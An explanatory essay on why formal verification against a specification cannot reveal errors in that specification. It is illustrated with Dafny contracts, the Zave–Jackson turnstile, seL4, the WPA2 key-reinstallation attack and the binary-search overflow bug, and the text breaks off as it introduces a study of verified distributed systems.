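# Why verification against a specification cannot detect specification errors

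## Verification, validation and the specification between them

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. They validate it by checking that the specification, and the system that follows it, serve the need the system was wanted for. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows. But the proof takes the specification as given, so if the specification leaves out something people need, a program can leave it out too and still be proved to meet the specification.

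### Two questions and several definitions

The usual shorthand for the difference between verification and validation comes from Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American company TRW. He published *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and returned to the subject in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), where he expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

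The questions are clearer than the definitions that went with them. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the definitions from the 1984 paper. Verification means determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation means evaluating the finished software for compliance with the software requirements. If these definitions are read literally, both checks compare the software with a document. If the document omits something necessary, the software could pass both and still be the wrong product.

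Later standards define validation as more than conformity to the document, though to differing degrees. *Validation (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work on systems engineering, collects several of these definitions. ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary for quality management, defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A 2015 standard from ISO and IEEE defines it in terms of confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use, goals and objectives "in the intended operational environment". A third definition, from IEEE, adds that the software must solve the right problem, and places the check at the end of each development activity, whereas Boehm's definition placed it once, at the end. The abstract of IEEE (2004), the 2004 edition of IEEE's standard 1012 on the subject, pairs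 conformity to the requirements of a development activity with satisfaction of "intended use and user needs".

The ISO 9000 definition is the easiest of these to satisfy on paper, since a company could gather excellent evidence that its system meets badly chosen requirements. The definition that mentions the operational environment is harder to satisfy this way, because someone has to examine the place where the system will run. So a reader learns little from the word "validated", or "verified", without knowing what the system was compared with.

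Everyday usage is looser still. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes verification against what was specified from validation against operational goals, but reports that practitioners no longer try to separate the two. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College reserve "verification" for formal techniques and note that some people use the word for validation or for plain testing. UC Irvine's slides list test, analysis, demonstration and inspection as the accepted methods of verification, so a vendor can truthfully call a product verified without having proved anything about it. In machine learning, "validation" means measuring a model on data kept out of its training, usually to choose between versions of it.

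In *Software Engineering*, a survey of the field, Boehm (1979) argued that engineers who turn "an arbitrary set of specifications" into a correct program have not met their full responsibility, because they must also help to arrive at an appropriate set. In one of his cases, the programmers of an order-processing system did what he called a beautiful job of structured, top-down programming, but had not spent enough effort deciding what belonged at the top. The finished system was more inefficient, error-prone and frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. He also reported that at one IBM software organisation, in a sample of about a million instructions of software a year, the average project's requirements changed by 25% during development. A specification that fitted the need when it was signed may therefore no longer fit when the program is ready.

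### A train door, taken apart

It is easy to confuse what people want, what they assume about the world, what they write down, and what they build. A small teaching example in UC Irvine's slides, a controller for train doors, shows how these can differ.

A requirement is something people want to be true in the world once a system is running. For a train, the requirement is roughly that nobody falls out while it is moving and that passengers can get off at stations. It refers to passengers and stations, but not to software.

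The controller has access to a speed signal and a door lock but not to passengers or stations, so the written statement has to use those terms. The specification in the slides is that the doors must lock and stay closed once ground speed reaches 1 mph, and must open when ground speed is 0. Engineers usually call such written items "requirements" as well, as the slides do, which causes much of the confusion. The program is the code in the controller.

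Domain assumptions sit between the requirement and the specification, and they state how the world outside the system behaves. The door rules protect people only if the speed signal matches the train's real speed and the door locks when the controller commands it. They also depend on the less obvious assumption that a train stands still only at a platform.

If the train halts at a red signal in a tunnel, its speed is 0, so the doors open onto the track, exactly as the specification demands. A tester who checks the code against the two rules will pass it, and so will a mathematician who proves that the code follows them. Neither rule applies between 0 and 1 mph, so a controller meets the specification whether it leaves the doors open or shuts them while the train moves at half a mile an hour. No railway used this specification, which was written to teach the bookkeeping of verification, but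 its mistakes are of an ordinary kind. Correcting them requires knowing something about trains.

### What a proof covers

Boehm's 1979 survey distinguished informal specifications in ordinary prose, formatted ones with a standard layout, and formal ones in mathematical notation with exactly defined meaning. Formal specifications take more training and time to write, but they remove almost all ambiguity and make it possible to prove mathematically that a program agrees with them. They can still be wrong about what is needed, and the train-door rules would be just as dangerous written in formal logic.

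For a single piece of a program, a formal specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what must hold before the program runs. The postcondition is what the program guarantees when it ends. Programmers call the pair a contract, and in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the precondition follows the word `requires` and the postcondition the word `ensures`. Take a small program that removes the first element of an array `a` and returns what is left as `rest`:

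```
method DropFirst(a: array<int>) returns (rest: array<int>)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures rest[..] == a[1..]
```

The second line is the precondition, which requires the array to contain at least one element. The caller must ensure this, and the contract guarantees nothing if the array is empty. The third line is the postcondition, which requires the result to equal everything in `a` from position 1 onward. Dafny counts positions from 0, so this skips the first element.

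A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the specification requires, so it shows whether the program meets the specification for that input only. A list of ten 32-bit integers can take about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> different values. Testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them, so testers rely on choosing inputs well.

A proof can cover every input without selecting particular ones. Suppose a program takes two numbers x and y and returns x if x ≥ y, and y otherwise. The postcondition is that the result is at least as large as both. If x ≥ y, the result is x, which is at least as large as both x and y. Otherwise, y is larger and the result is y, so the postcondition holds again. The argument doesn't depend on particular values of x and y, so it holds for every pair. Proofs about programs with loops also need a statement that stays true on each pass through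 the loop, but they are general for the same reason.

People make mistakes in long proofs, and Boehm cited an analysis of errors in published program proofs as one reason to expect "considerably less than a full guarantee" from formal verification. Proof checkers largely solve this problem. These programs accept a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, three widely used systems, a person or another program supplies the proof and a small core of the system checks it. Dafny instead turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, often with hints from the programmer. In each case the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but still has to trust the checker and the other things the proof takes for granted, which specialists call the trusted base.

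The checker receives the program, the contract and the proof, but not the English sentence from which somebody wrote the contract, so it cannot check the contract against that sentence. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the array program above in which the only difference that matters is the postcondition. It equates the result with `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which is every element except the last, a plausible mistake. A program that removes the wrong end of the array meets that contract on every input, and Dafny verifies it.

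This example comes from a benchmark of 182 pairs of English descriptions and contracts, derived from 62 textbook programs. In each pair, either the description or the contract was deliberately altered so that the two disagree. Dafny verifies the code in all 182 cases. The benchmark includes only pairs whose code verifies, so this result doesn't measure how often such mismatches occur in real projects, but it does show that code can pass verification despite a variety of them.

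### A sorting program that does not sort

The neatest example in the same paper is sorting. Somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in increasing order". In Dafny, with `a` for the input list and `b` for the output:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The contract requires that whenever position i comes before position j in the output, the item at i is no larger than the item at j. `|b|` is the length of the output. There is no precondition, so the contract covers every list. It looks right, and a correct sorting program meets it.

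If we replace the program's body with the single instruction `b := []`, it ignores the input and returns an empty list. The contract requires that the program never return two items in the wrong order. An empty list has no positions i and j with 0 ≤ i < j < 0. A statement about all members of an empty collection is true, so the postcondition holds for every input and Dafny accepts the program.

The proof contains no error, but the postcondition never mentions the input `a`, so a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also verify. A test based on the same specification, which gives the program 3, 1, 2 and checks whether the output is in order, passes too. A person who saw the empty screen would object at once, but they would be comparing the output with what they wanted, which is validation.

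The missing clause is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Dafny has a ready-made notion for this, the multiset, a collection in which order is irrelevant but repetition counts:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line added, Dafny rejects the empty-list program. The input 3, 1, 2 contains one 3, but the output contains none. The two multisets are equal only when the input is empty, and the contract covers every list, so no proof exists.

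The words "the same number of times" matter too. Here are four programs, each with its output for the input 2, 1, 2, and whether it meets each of three versions of the specification on all inputs.

| Program | Output for 2, 1, 2 | In order | In order, same items | In order, same items, same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | 1, 2, 2 | meets | meets | meets |
| Returns an empty list | (empty) | meets | fails | fails |
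| Sorts and drops repeats | 1, 2 | meets | meets | fails |
| Returns the input unchanged | 2, 1, 2 | fails | fails | fails |

The first version is a weak specification, meaning one that allows behaviour the requirement forbids. The middle version is also weak, but its weakness is harder to notice because the program that drops repeats sorts any list without repeats correctly. The last version is faithful, meaning it allows exactly the behaviour the requirement allows. This can be checked directly for lists of numbers. The first item of the output must be no larger than any other, and the output must hold the same items as the input, so the first item must be the smallest number in the input. Removing that item from both lists and repeating the argument on what remains shows that the sorted list is the only output the specification allows.

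An error that made the contract too strong would have been noticed sooner. Suppose the author had taken "increasing" strictly and written `<` instead of `<=`. Together with the multiset clause, this would make the contract impossible to satisfy for an input such as 2, 2, because neither 2 is smaller than the other. Every attempt at a proof would fail, and somebody would look for the reason. With the weak contract, the proof succeeds, so there is no failure to investigate.

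Even the repaired contract is faithful only to what a particular user wants. Suppose the list holds student records to be sorted by grade, and the first clause is adapted to compare grades. Two students with the same grade may now come out in either order. If a teacher had already sorted the records by name and expects them to stay alphabetical within each grade, the contract is again too weak, because a program that shuffles students with equal grades would still pass the proof. The same contract is faithful for a teacher who does not care about the order within a grade. Finding out which order a teacher wants requires asking.

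## Why a proof cannot show that its specification is wrong

Suppose the two teachers from the sorting example use the same verified program. One needs alphabetical order within each grade and the other doesn't. The proof checker gives both the same result, because its input doesn't include what either teacher needs.

### What goes into the answer

The same reasoning applies to every verifier and every specification.

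1. A verifier's answer depends on the program and the specification. It may also need a proof or hints, but these only help it to reach the answer.
2. The requirement is not one of these inputs.
3. If the requirement changes while the program and the specification stay the same, the answer therefore stays the same.
4. For any specification that some program can meet, we can describe one requirement that it captures exactly and another that it misses.
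5. So the answer is the same whether or not the specification captures what people want, and nobody can tell from the answer which is the case.

None of these steps depends on the power of the verifier or the length of the proof, so better tools don't change the conclusion. The same steps apply to tests if the tester takes the expected results from the specification. Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on software safety, writes in a column that egdaylight quotes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Finding out that a specification is wrong requires another source of information, such as a second description of the need, an observation of the world, or the opinion of a person who will use the system.

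The earlier program that returns the larger of two numbers illustrates the possible combinations. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as both numbers, and it is easy to overlook how weak this is while following the proof. A program that returns abs(x) + abs(y) also meets the postcondition, but for 3 and 5 it returns 8. A faithful contract adds that the result must equal x or y. A different mistake, typing "at most" for "at least" in the faithful contract, would make it require the smaller number.

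In the table, a right program does what people want, and a right specification is faithful.

| Program | Specification | Verifier's report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Verified | The program returns the larger number, and the contract is the faithful one |
| Wrong | Right | Not verified | The program returns abs(x) + abs(y), and the contract is the faithful one |
| Right | Wrong | Verified if the specification allows what the program does, otherwise not | The program returns the larger number. It passes if the contract omits "equal to x or y" and fails if the contract has "at most" |
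| Wrong | Wrong | Verified if the specification allows what the program does, otherwise not | The program returns abs(x) + abs(y). It passes if the contract omits "equal to x or y" and fails if the contract has "at most" |

Verification rules out only the combination of a wrong program and a right specification. A buyer who already has good reason to trust the specification can therefore conclude from a proof that the program is right. Otherwise, the buyer learns only that the program meets the specification, and both may be wrong.

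A "not verified" result excludes even less than a "verified" one. In principle, it rules out the case in which the program and its contract are both right. But automatic solvers sometimes fail to prove true statements, so a correct program with a faithful contract can also fail verification.

### A turnstile at the zoo

To say that a specification is wrong, one needs a standard for a right one. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, gave a standard that Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, still teach to software students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula":

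E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S is the specification, and E stands for the domain assumptions, which hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from those on its left. So a specification is good enough if a machine that meets it must bring about what people want, provided the world behaves as assumed.

Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor puts a coin in the slot and pushes the barrier to an intermediate position. From there the barrier turns by itself and moves the visitor gently inside. A small computer can lock the barrier so that nobody can push it, and can unlock it again. The computer receives a signal for each coin and each push, but none when somebody enters.

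The zoo has two requirements. Nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter. Coins and entries don't have to alternate, because a schoolteacher may want to pay for a whole class at once. Jackson and Zave therefore write the first requirement as a rule that the number of entries so far must never exceed the number of coins so far.

That rule cannot serve as the specification, because the computer can't detect entries or make anybody insert a coin. The derivation has to replace entries with things the computer can detect or control, and each step needs a domain assumption.

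- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes. If the computer keeps pushes from exceeding coins, entries can't exceed coins either. This is slightly stricter than the zoo asked for, but it has to be, because nothing can stop the barrier once a visitor has pushed it.
- Nobody can push a locked barrier. Jackson and Zave assume this only if lock and unlock signals alternate, because they do not know what the mechanism does otherwise. The specification must therefore require the signals to alternate.
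- Hydraulic damping slows the barrier. At least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. After the last paid push, the computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier.

The second requirement goes through similar steps. The finished specification has five rules:

- Send unlock and lock signals alternately, starting with unlock.
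- If the barrier is locked and pushes equal coins, don't unlock it.
- If the barrier is unlocked and coins exceed pushes, don't lock it.
- If the barrier is locked and coins exceed pushes, unlock it within 250 milliseconds.
- If the barrier is unlocked and pushes equal coins, lock it within 760 milliseconds.

The rules refer only to signals the computer receives or sends, so a programmer can implement them without knowing anything about zoos. Jackson and Zave call their derivation "somewhat too informal to constitute a proof", but they list exactly which assumptions and rules a proof would have to use.

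The 760 milliseconds are useful because if another coin arrives during that time, the computer doesn't need to lock the barrier, and visitors pass through more smoothly. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits to one that locks at once, but waiting is safe only as long as the damping works.

Now suppose the damper wears out and the barrier turns in 300 milliseconds. Ann has paid. Ben, behind her, has not.

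| Time | Event | Coins | Pushes | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Ann pushes | 1 | 1 | Lock within 760 ms |
| 300 ms | Ann is inside | 1 | 1 | Lock before 760 ms |
| 320 ms | Ben pushes | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| A minute later | Cara pays | 2 | 2 | Lock within 760 ms |

Ben gets in free, so the first requirement fails. The rule about locking applies only when pushes equal coins, and after Ben's push they are no longer equal, so the computer may lock the barrier but doesn't have to, and more people can walk in without paying. Cara arrives next in the table and pays. Her coin makes the totals equal again, so the computer must lock the barrier unless she pushes first. If she takes a second to put her purse away, she is locked out, and the rules forbid unlocking the barrier until somebody inserts another coin.

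The software followed all five rules throughout. Any proof that it meets the specification remains valid, and so does the reasoning from E and S to R. But that reasoning depends on the damping working, and the damping has failed. A technician could find the fault with a stopwatch, but not by rereading the proof. Jackson and Zave insist on writing domain assumptions as statements that somebody could refute by looking at the turnstile. For example, a visitor who jumps over the barrier refutes the assumption that every entry follows a push.

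### Nothing above the top

It helps to write the requirement in mathematical notation too, and to have a machine check that E and S imply R. For the train doors in the previous section, somebody would have had to write down that trains stand still only at platforms, and a person who knows railways would have objected. But R can be wrong just as S could, because the checker only compares S with R, and nothing compares R with what people want.

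The turnstile has this problem even with a perfect damper, because the English requirements were about people and the formulas are only about totals. Suppose Dan inserts a coin, and Eve steps in front of him and pushes. There is one coin, one push and one entry, and the barrier locks. The first formal requirement holds because entries don't exceed coins. The second, that the machine will not prevent an entry while entries are fewer than coins, also holds because the two totals are equal. Yet Eve has entered without paying, and Dan, who paid, is still outside.

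Somebody could write a stricter requirement about who paid and check the totals against it. The zoo might reject that requirement because it would cause trouble for the schoolteacher, and might leave queue-jumping to the staff. Jackson and Zave leave such decisions to the customer. They also ask how far to trace a requirement back to the goals behind it. The requirement might really be about the zoo's profits, in which case the developers could recommend free entry or selling the land. Wherever the customer stops, there is no higher statement against which to prove the topmost one.

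De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that because people's requirements start out informal and programs are formal, the step from one to the other must itself be informal. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagined a longer chain. The people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician whose program must distinguish two volts from four on a particular wire. Smith asked whose intention the word "correct" refers to.

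Real projects do add levels at the top, and they gain something from it. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification describes. They acknowledge that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but reply that the specification is a third the size of the code in the same notation and uses simpler concepts. They also describe a still more abstract model that covers only access control, meaning which programs may use which parts of the system. In 2009 they had proved that model secure but had not yet connected it to the proof about the code.

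Each level up helps by giving people less to read and judge, but a short statement can still be wrong, as the formula about coins and entries shows.

### When a failed proof points at the specification

A successful proof can't reveal a specification error, but a failed attempt sometimes can. This happens when the specification contradicts itself, so that no program can meet it, or when somebody wrote the program from an independent understanding of the need and the program does something the specification forbids.

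Both conditions are narrower than they sound. A contradiction makes verification fail only if it is in the postcondition, as in the sorting contract that required strictly increasing output even for a list with repeats. A contradictory precondition makes the specification vacuous. For example, a contract that begins `requires n > 0 && n < 0` covers no input, so every program meets it and Dafny accepts whatever follows. Even a contradictory postcondition can pass if the verifier doesn't also require proof that the program terminates, because a program that runs forever never returns a wrong result.

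Writing the program independently of the specification has a similar limit. If the contract has "at most" typed for "at least", a programmer who was told to return the larger number writes a correct program, the proof fails, and whoever investigates finds the typing error. A programmer who works only from the contract returns the smaller number, so the proof succeeds and the error survives. But if the contract instead omits "equal to x or y", the independent programmer's correct program passes too. An independent program can therefore expose a specification that forbids something people want, but not one that only allows too much, unless the program happens to be wrong in another way that leads somebody to look.

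A failed verification does not show whether the program or the specification is wrong. Somebody has to decide, and may mistakenly change a correct program to fit a faulty specification.

The seL4 project shows how much this kind of failure can reveal. It had three layers: the abstract specification, an executable specification that a tool translated from a prototype written in Haskell, and the C code. The verification team wrote the abstract specification while a separate development team completed the design, the prototype and the C code, although the two teams talked constantly.

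Proving that the executable specification agrees with the abstract one led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Klein and colleagues attribute about half of these 500 changes to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest to convenience in the proof. At most 200 of the roughly 250 changes due to bugs can have been in the executable specification, so roughly 50 to 250 were in the abstract one.

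Most of the algorithmic errors were missing checks on user input, side effects that broke a property the rest of the kernel relied on, or overly strong assumptions about what is true while an operation runs. The team found such errors because the proof had to establish over 150 invariants as well as agreement between the two specifications. Invariants are statements that must remain true through every operation, such as that objects in the kernel's memory never overlap. An algorithm that breaks an invariant fails the proof even if both specifications describe it in the same way.

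The later proof about the C code led to 34 changes of another kind, because the specifications had left out restrictions in the implementation that users of the kernel need to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. The proof failed because the program didn't do everything the specification described. If both teams had misunderstood a kernel operation in the same way, that error would not have made the proof fail. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't guarantee that the specification describes "the behaviour the user expects".

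De Millo and colleagues objected that checking a program against its specification has value only if people derive the two independently. They argued that in practice people change each in response to the other, until the two are no longer separate checks on each other. The seL4 record supports part of this objection. The teams made hundreds of adjustments to bring the layers into agreement, so that agreement is weak evidence that the specification was right to begin with.

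But the objection goes too far when applied to programs. Programmers wrote the C code from a precise, low-level specification, so the code was not independent of it. Student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had already uncovered 16 defects in the implementation. Verification then found another 144, mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and failures to update code after a change. So checking a program against the specification it depends on can still be worthwhile, but such a program provides little evidence about the specification. A program also lacks independence when one language model writes both it and the specification.

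### The critics of 1979, 1985 and 1988

De Millo and colleagues spend only a few paragraphs of their paper on the informal step and the loss of independence. Their main argument is about why people believe proofs. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, use the result and connect it with other results. Proofs about programs are long and dull, and nobody reads them, so people can't come to trust them this way. They also predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone ever built one, would reject every real program, so that its message "will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

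That prediction was wrong. The seL4 proof is about 200,000 lines long, and people can trust it without reading it because a proof checker checks every step. The paper dismissed both human readers and fully automatic verifiers, but it did not cover the method the seL4 team used, in which people guide the proof and a machine checks it.

The paper also argued that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. Re-verifying seL4 after one awkward change, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about 17% of the original proof effort. That was far less work than starting again, but still out of proportion to the change.

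Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, revisited the argument in light of what modern proof tools had achieved. They agree that proving and programming are social activities, but they deny that formal verification conflicts with this, and want it to make collaboration easier. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that when a Harvard colleague chose the original paper for a collection of classics, another colleague accused it of polemical overreach. The charge is fair with respect to the paper's predictions.

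The paper's account of what a successful proof means has lasted better. A programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" knows that the program agrees with its specification, but not how safe or dependable it is, or what happens outside its working limits. The paper also observed that real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. To specify that payroll faithfully, somebody would have to know and include every rate.

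Smith opened his paper, written for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, with a false alarm. By his account, on October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was on its way to the United States. An informal conference concluded that an attack was very unlikely, because international tension was not particularly high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody retaliated. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth, which the designers had not predicted.

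Smith points out that nobody had proved that system correct, but he asks whether a proof would have helped. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the trouble was in E. If the designers had specified that the system must report strong echoes from a certain direction as missiles, a program could have met that specification and still reported the moon as a missile. The people at the conference got the answer right because they used facts the system did not have, such as where Khrushchev was.

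Smith argues that every program works with a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. He describes traffic lights that detect cars by their metal and so fail to detect bicycles. Mathematics can establish how a program relates to the model, but there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. He concludes that people should not call proving programs correct "verification", and that even if all the new military systems were proved correct, we would have no reason to feel safer.

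In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) agrees that a correctness proof doesn't guarantee that a program does what we intend, and writes that almost everybody in software engineering, including people who verify programs, accepts this. But he rejects the more pessimistic conclusions, because some needs are themselves mathematical. If people want a chip to multiply numbers correctly, the requirement is about numbers, so there is little room for the model to differ from the thing itself, although the physical chip can still fail. Ladkin also answers Smith's claim that systems which depend on human behaviour resist formal treatment. He argues that the specification can state how the system will behave if the operator follows the procedure, but admits that making sure the operator does so is not a matter of logic.

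That reply has the same form as Jackson and Zave's formula, with the operator's conduct among the domain assumptions, and it leaves the same gap. Ladkin says he would certainly sleep more easily if somebody had proved all the systems correct, and a proof would remove one source of failure. Besides the moonrise, Smith describes a false alarm that began when an operator mounted a training tape containing a simulated Soviet attack, and another in which a faulty chip put random digits into the count of missiles. But he attributes none of the three to a program that departed from its specification.

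The philosopher James Fetzer started a louder dispute in 1988 with "Program Verification: The Very Idea", an article in *Communications of the ACM*. His argument concerned a different gap, between the abstract mathematical object that a proof is about and the physical process of a program running on a machine. He held that no deduction can guarantee what a physical process will do. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, remembers the article as claiming that program verification is impossible and that the US government should stop funding it. In a later online exchange, Fetzer protested that he had always accepted that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

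The seL4 team accepts the modest reading of Fetzer's claim. Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute" and list the compiler and the hardware among the things they assume to be correct. The stronger claim, that verification is impossible, is false. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), whose title echoes Fetzer's, begins with small programs that Alan Turing and John von Neumann proved correct in the early days of computing.

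Ladkin gives a shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and one is free to choose a specification that is true of everything. Every program satisfies such a specification, and the proof takes one step. But the specification would be useless to anyone who wanted the program to do something in particular.

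## Reading a proof claim: what was proved and what was assumed

A buyer who hears that a program is "proved correct" therefore needs to know which specification the proof used. Published proofs come with a theorem, so the information is usually available, but announcements tend to paraphrase it and the paraphrase is often broader. Five steps recover most of what a buyer needs:

1. Find the exact theorem.
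2. List its preconditions.
3. List what it assumes about the environment, such as how numbers, networks and disks behave.
4. List the trusted base, everything the proof takes for granted.
5. Ask which wanted properties the theorem never mentions.

The third and fourth lists overlap, because a proof may treat the disk as part of the environment or as part of the trusted base. Including the disk matters more than which list it is on. A specialist can do the first four steps for a buyer, but the fifth depends on what the buyer wants.

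### A secure handshake and a reused key

In 2017, all modern protected Wi-Fi networks relied on the WPA2 protocol. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the device that provides the Wi-Fi signal. This 4-way handshake confirms that both sides know the network's password and gives them a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for the standard behind WPA2, with a separate proof for each part of the protocol.

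The theorem establishes that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the handshake messages, so each side knows who the other is. This is narrower than the short version of the result, which is that the handshake is secure. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the proof as good and apparently correct work.

Other proofs cover the encryption that follows the handshake, and they assume that nonces never repeat. A nonce is a number that a sender may use only once with a given key. In WPA2 it is a packet counter, which resets whenever the device installs a key. The device combines the key and the counter to produce a string of bits, the keystream, and uses it to encrypt the message.

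Between the two proofs lies the moment when the device installs the key. The formal models of the handshake did not include that moment, so nothing in them prevented a device from installing the same key twice. Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed in 2017 how to exploit this:

1. The access point sends the third handshake message. The phone installs the key, replies with the fourth message and starts sending encrypted data.
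2. An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key again and resets its counter.
5. The phone's next packets use the same key and the same counter values as earlier ones, and therefore the same keystream.

A four-bit example shows why the last step is harmful. The phone scrambles a message by flipping each bit where the keystream has a 1. With the keystream 1011, the message 0110 becomes 1101. An attacker who knows that the message was 0110, perhaps because every phone sends it, can compare it with 1101 to recover the keystream. If the phone later scrambles a secret message with the same keystream and sends 1000, the attacker can flip the same bits back and read 0011.

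The attacker never learns the key or forges a handshake message. Vanhoef and Piessens point out that both proved statements remain true throughout the attack. The encryption proofs also remain true, but their precondition has failed, so they no longer apply to the phone's traffic. Nobody had proved the handshake and encryption secure together.

The weakness was in the Wi-Fi standard, so a device that followed the standard correctly was likely to be vulnerable. Some Linux and Android devices were worse off because a remark in the standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. When the third message arrived again, those devices installed the cleared key, which was all zeros. The fix was to make devices install a key only once, which didn't require a new protocol. Vanhoef found the problem while proofreading another paper, when he reread a line of code that installs the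 key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

A reader of the two proofs in 2005 could similarly have asked, without looking at any code, which theorem or part of the design guaranteed each precondition. No theorem about WPA2 established that nonces never repeat.

Researchers later built a formal model in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The model shows the attacks when the countermeasures are left out, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures are in place. But a model that includes one weakness can still omit others. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) extends an earlier model of WPA2 that had already exposed the key reinstallation attacks. The extended model also includes keys that an attacker can guess, such as many people's passwords, and it exposes another attack that the earlier results had not shown.

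### The average of two large numbers

Proofs also depend on assumptions about the machine, some so familiar that nobody writes them down. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained a bug. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

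The faulty line computes the middle position:

```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Here `low` and `high` are the ends of the part of the list still to be searched. The search works only if the middle lies between them. For whole numbers in mathematics, it always does. But Java stores an `int` in 32 bits, so it can hold at most 2,147,483,647. If a sum is larger, the computer in effect subtracts 4,294,967,296, which makes the result negative.

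A bug report on file with the open-source Java project OpenJDK (2004) gives an example that is easy to follow by hand. The program searches for a single 1 at the end of an array of 1,100,000,000 entries, where all the others are 0. Every middle item is 0, so the search always moves to the upper half and `high` stays at 1,099,999,999.

| Round | low | low + high | mid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
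| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999, stored as −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

In round 6 the program tries to read item −1,064,671,149, and Java stops with an error that contains this number. The library halved the sum by shifting its bits, which rounds down. In C, the same mistake has unpredictable results.

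Bentley's reasoning is valid for a machine whose integers have no upper limit. On 32-bit integers it holds for lists of up to 2<sup>30</sup> items, because the sum of two positions in such a list is at most 2,147,483,646, which still fits. Bloch puts the first failures at 2<sup>30</sup> items, but by this arithmetic they begin at 2<sup>30</sup> + 1. For 32-bit integers, the theorem needed a precondition limiting the length of the list.

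Bloch notes that such a list was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. The missing precondition was therefore harmless when Bentley wrote his proof and became dangerous as computer memories grew, although nobody had changed the program.

One repair is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`. In round 6 this gives 1,082,812,499, and no intermediate result is larger than `high`. Bloch also proposed a repair for C that added `low` and `high` first and corrected the result afterwards. He replaced it in 2008 because a reader pointed out that the 1999 C standard leaves the result undefined if the addition overflows.

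Bloch concludes that proving a program correct isn't enough and that people must also test it. That is good advice, but Bentley did test his program, and testing it with a billion items was hardly practical in 1986. Writing down the assumption that integers have no upper limit would have revealed the problem without a computer. Many current verification tools model 32-bit integers accurately, so a reader should check whether the theorem is about 32-bit or mathematical integers.

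### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

The binary search proof was on paper. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages go astray or, in IronFleet and Verdi, when a machine fails. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

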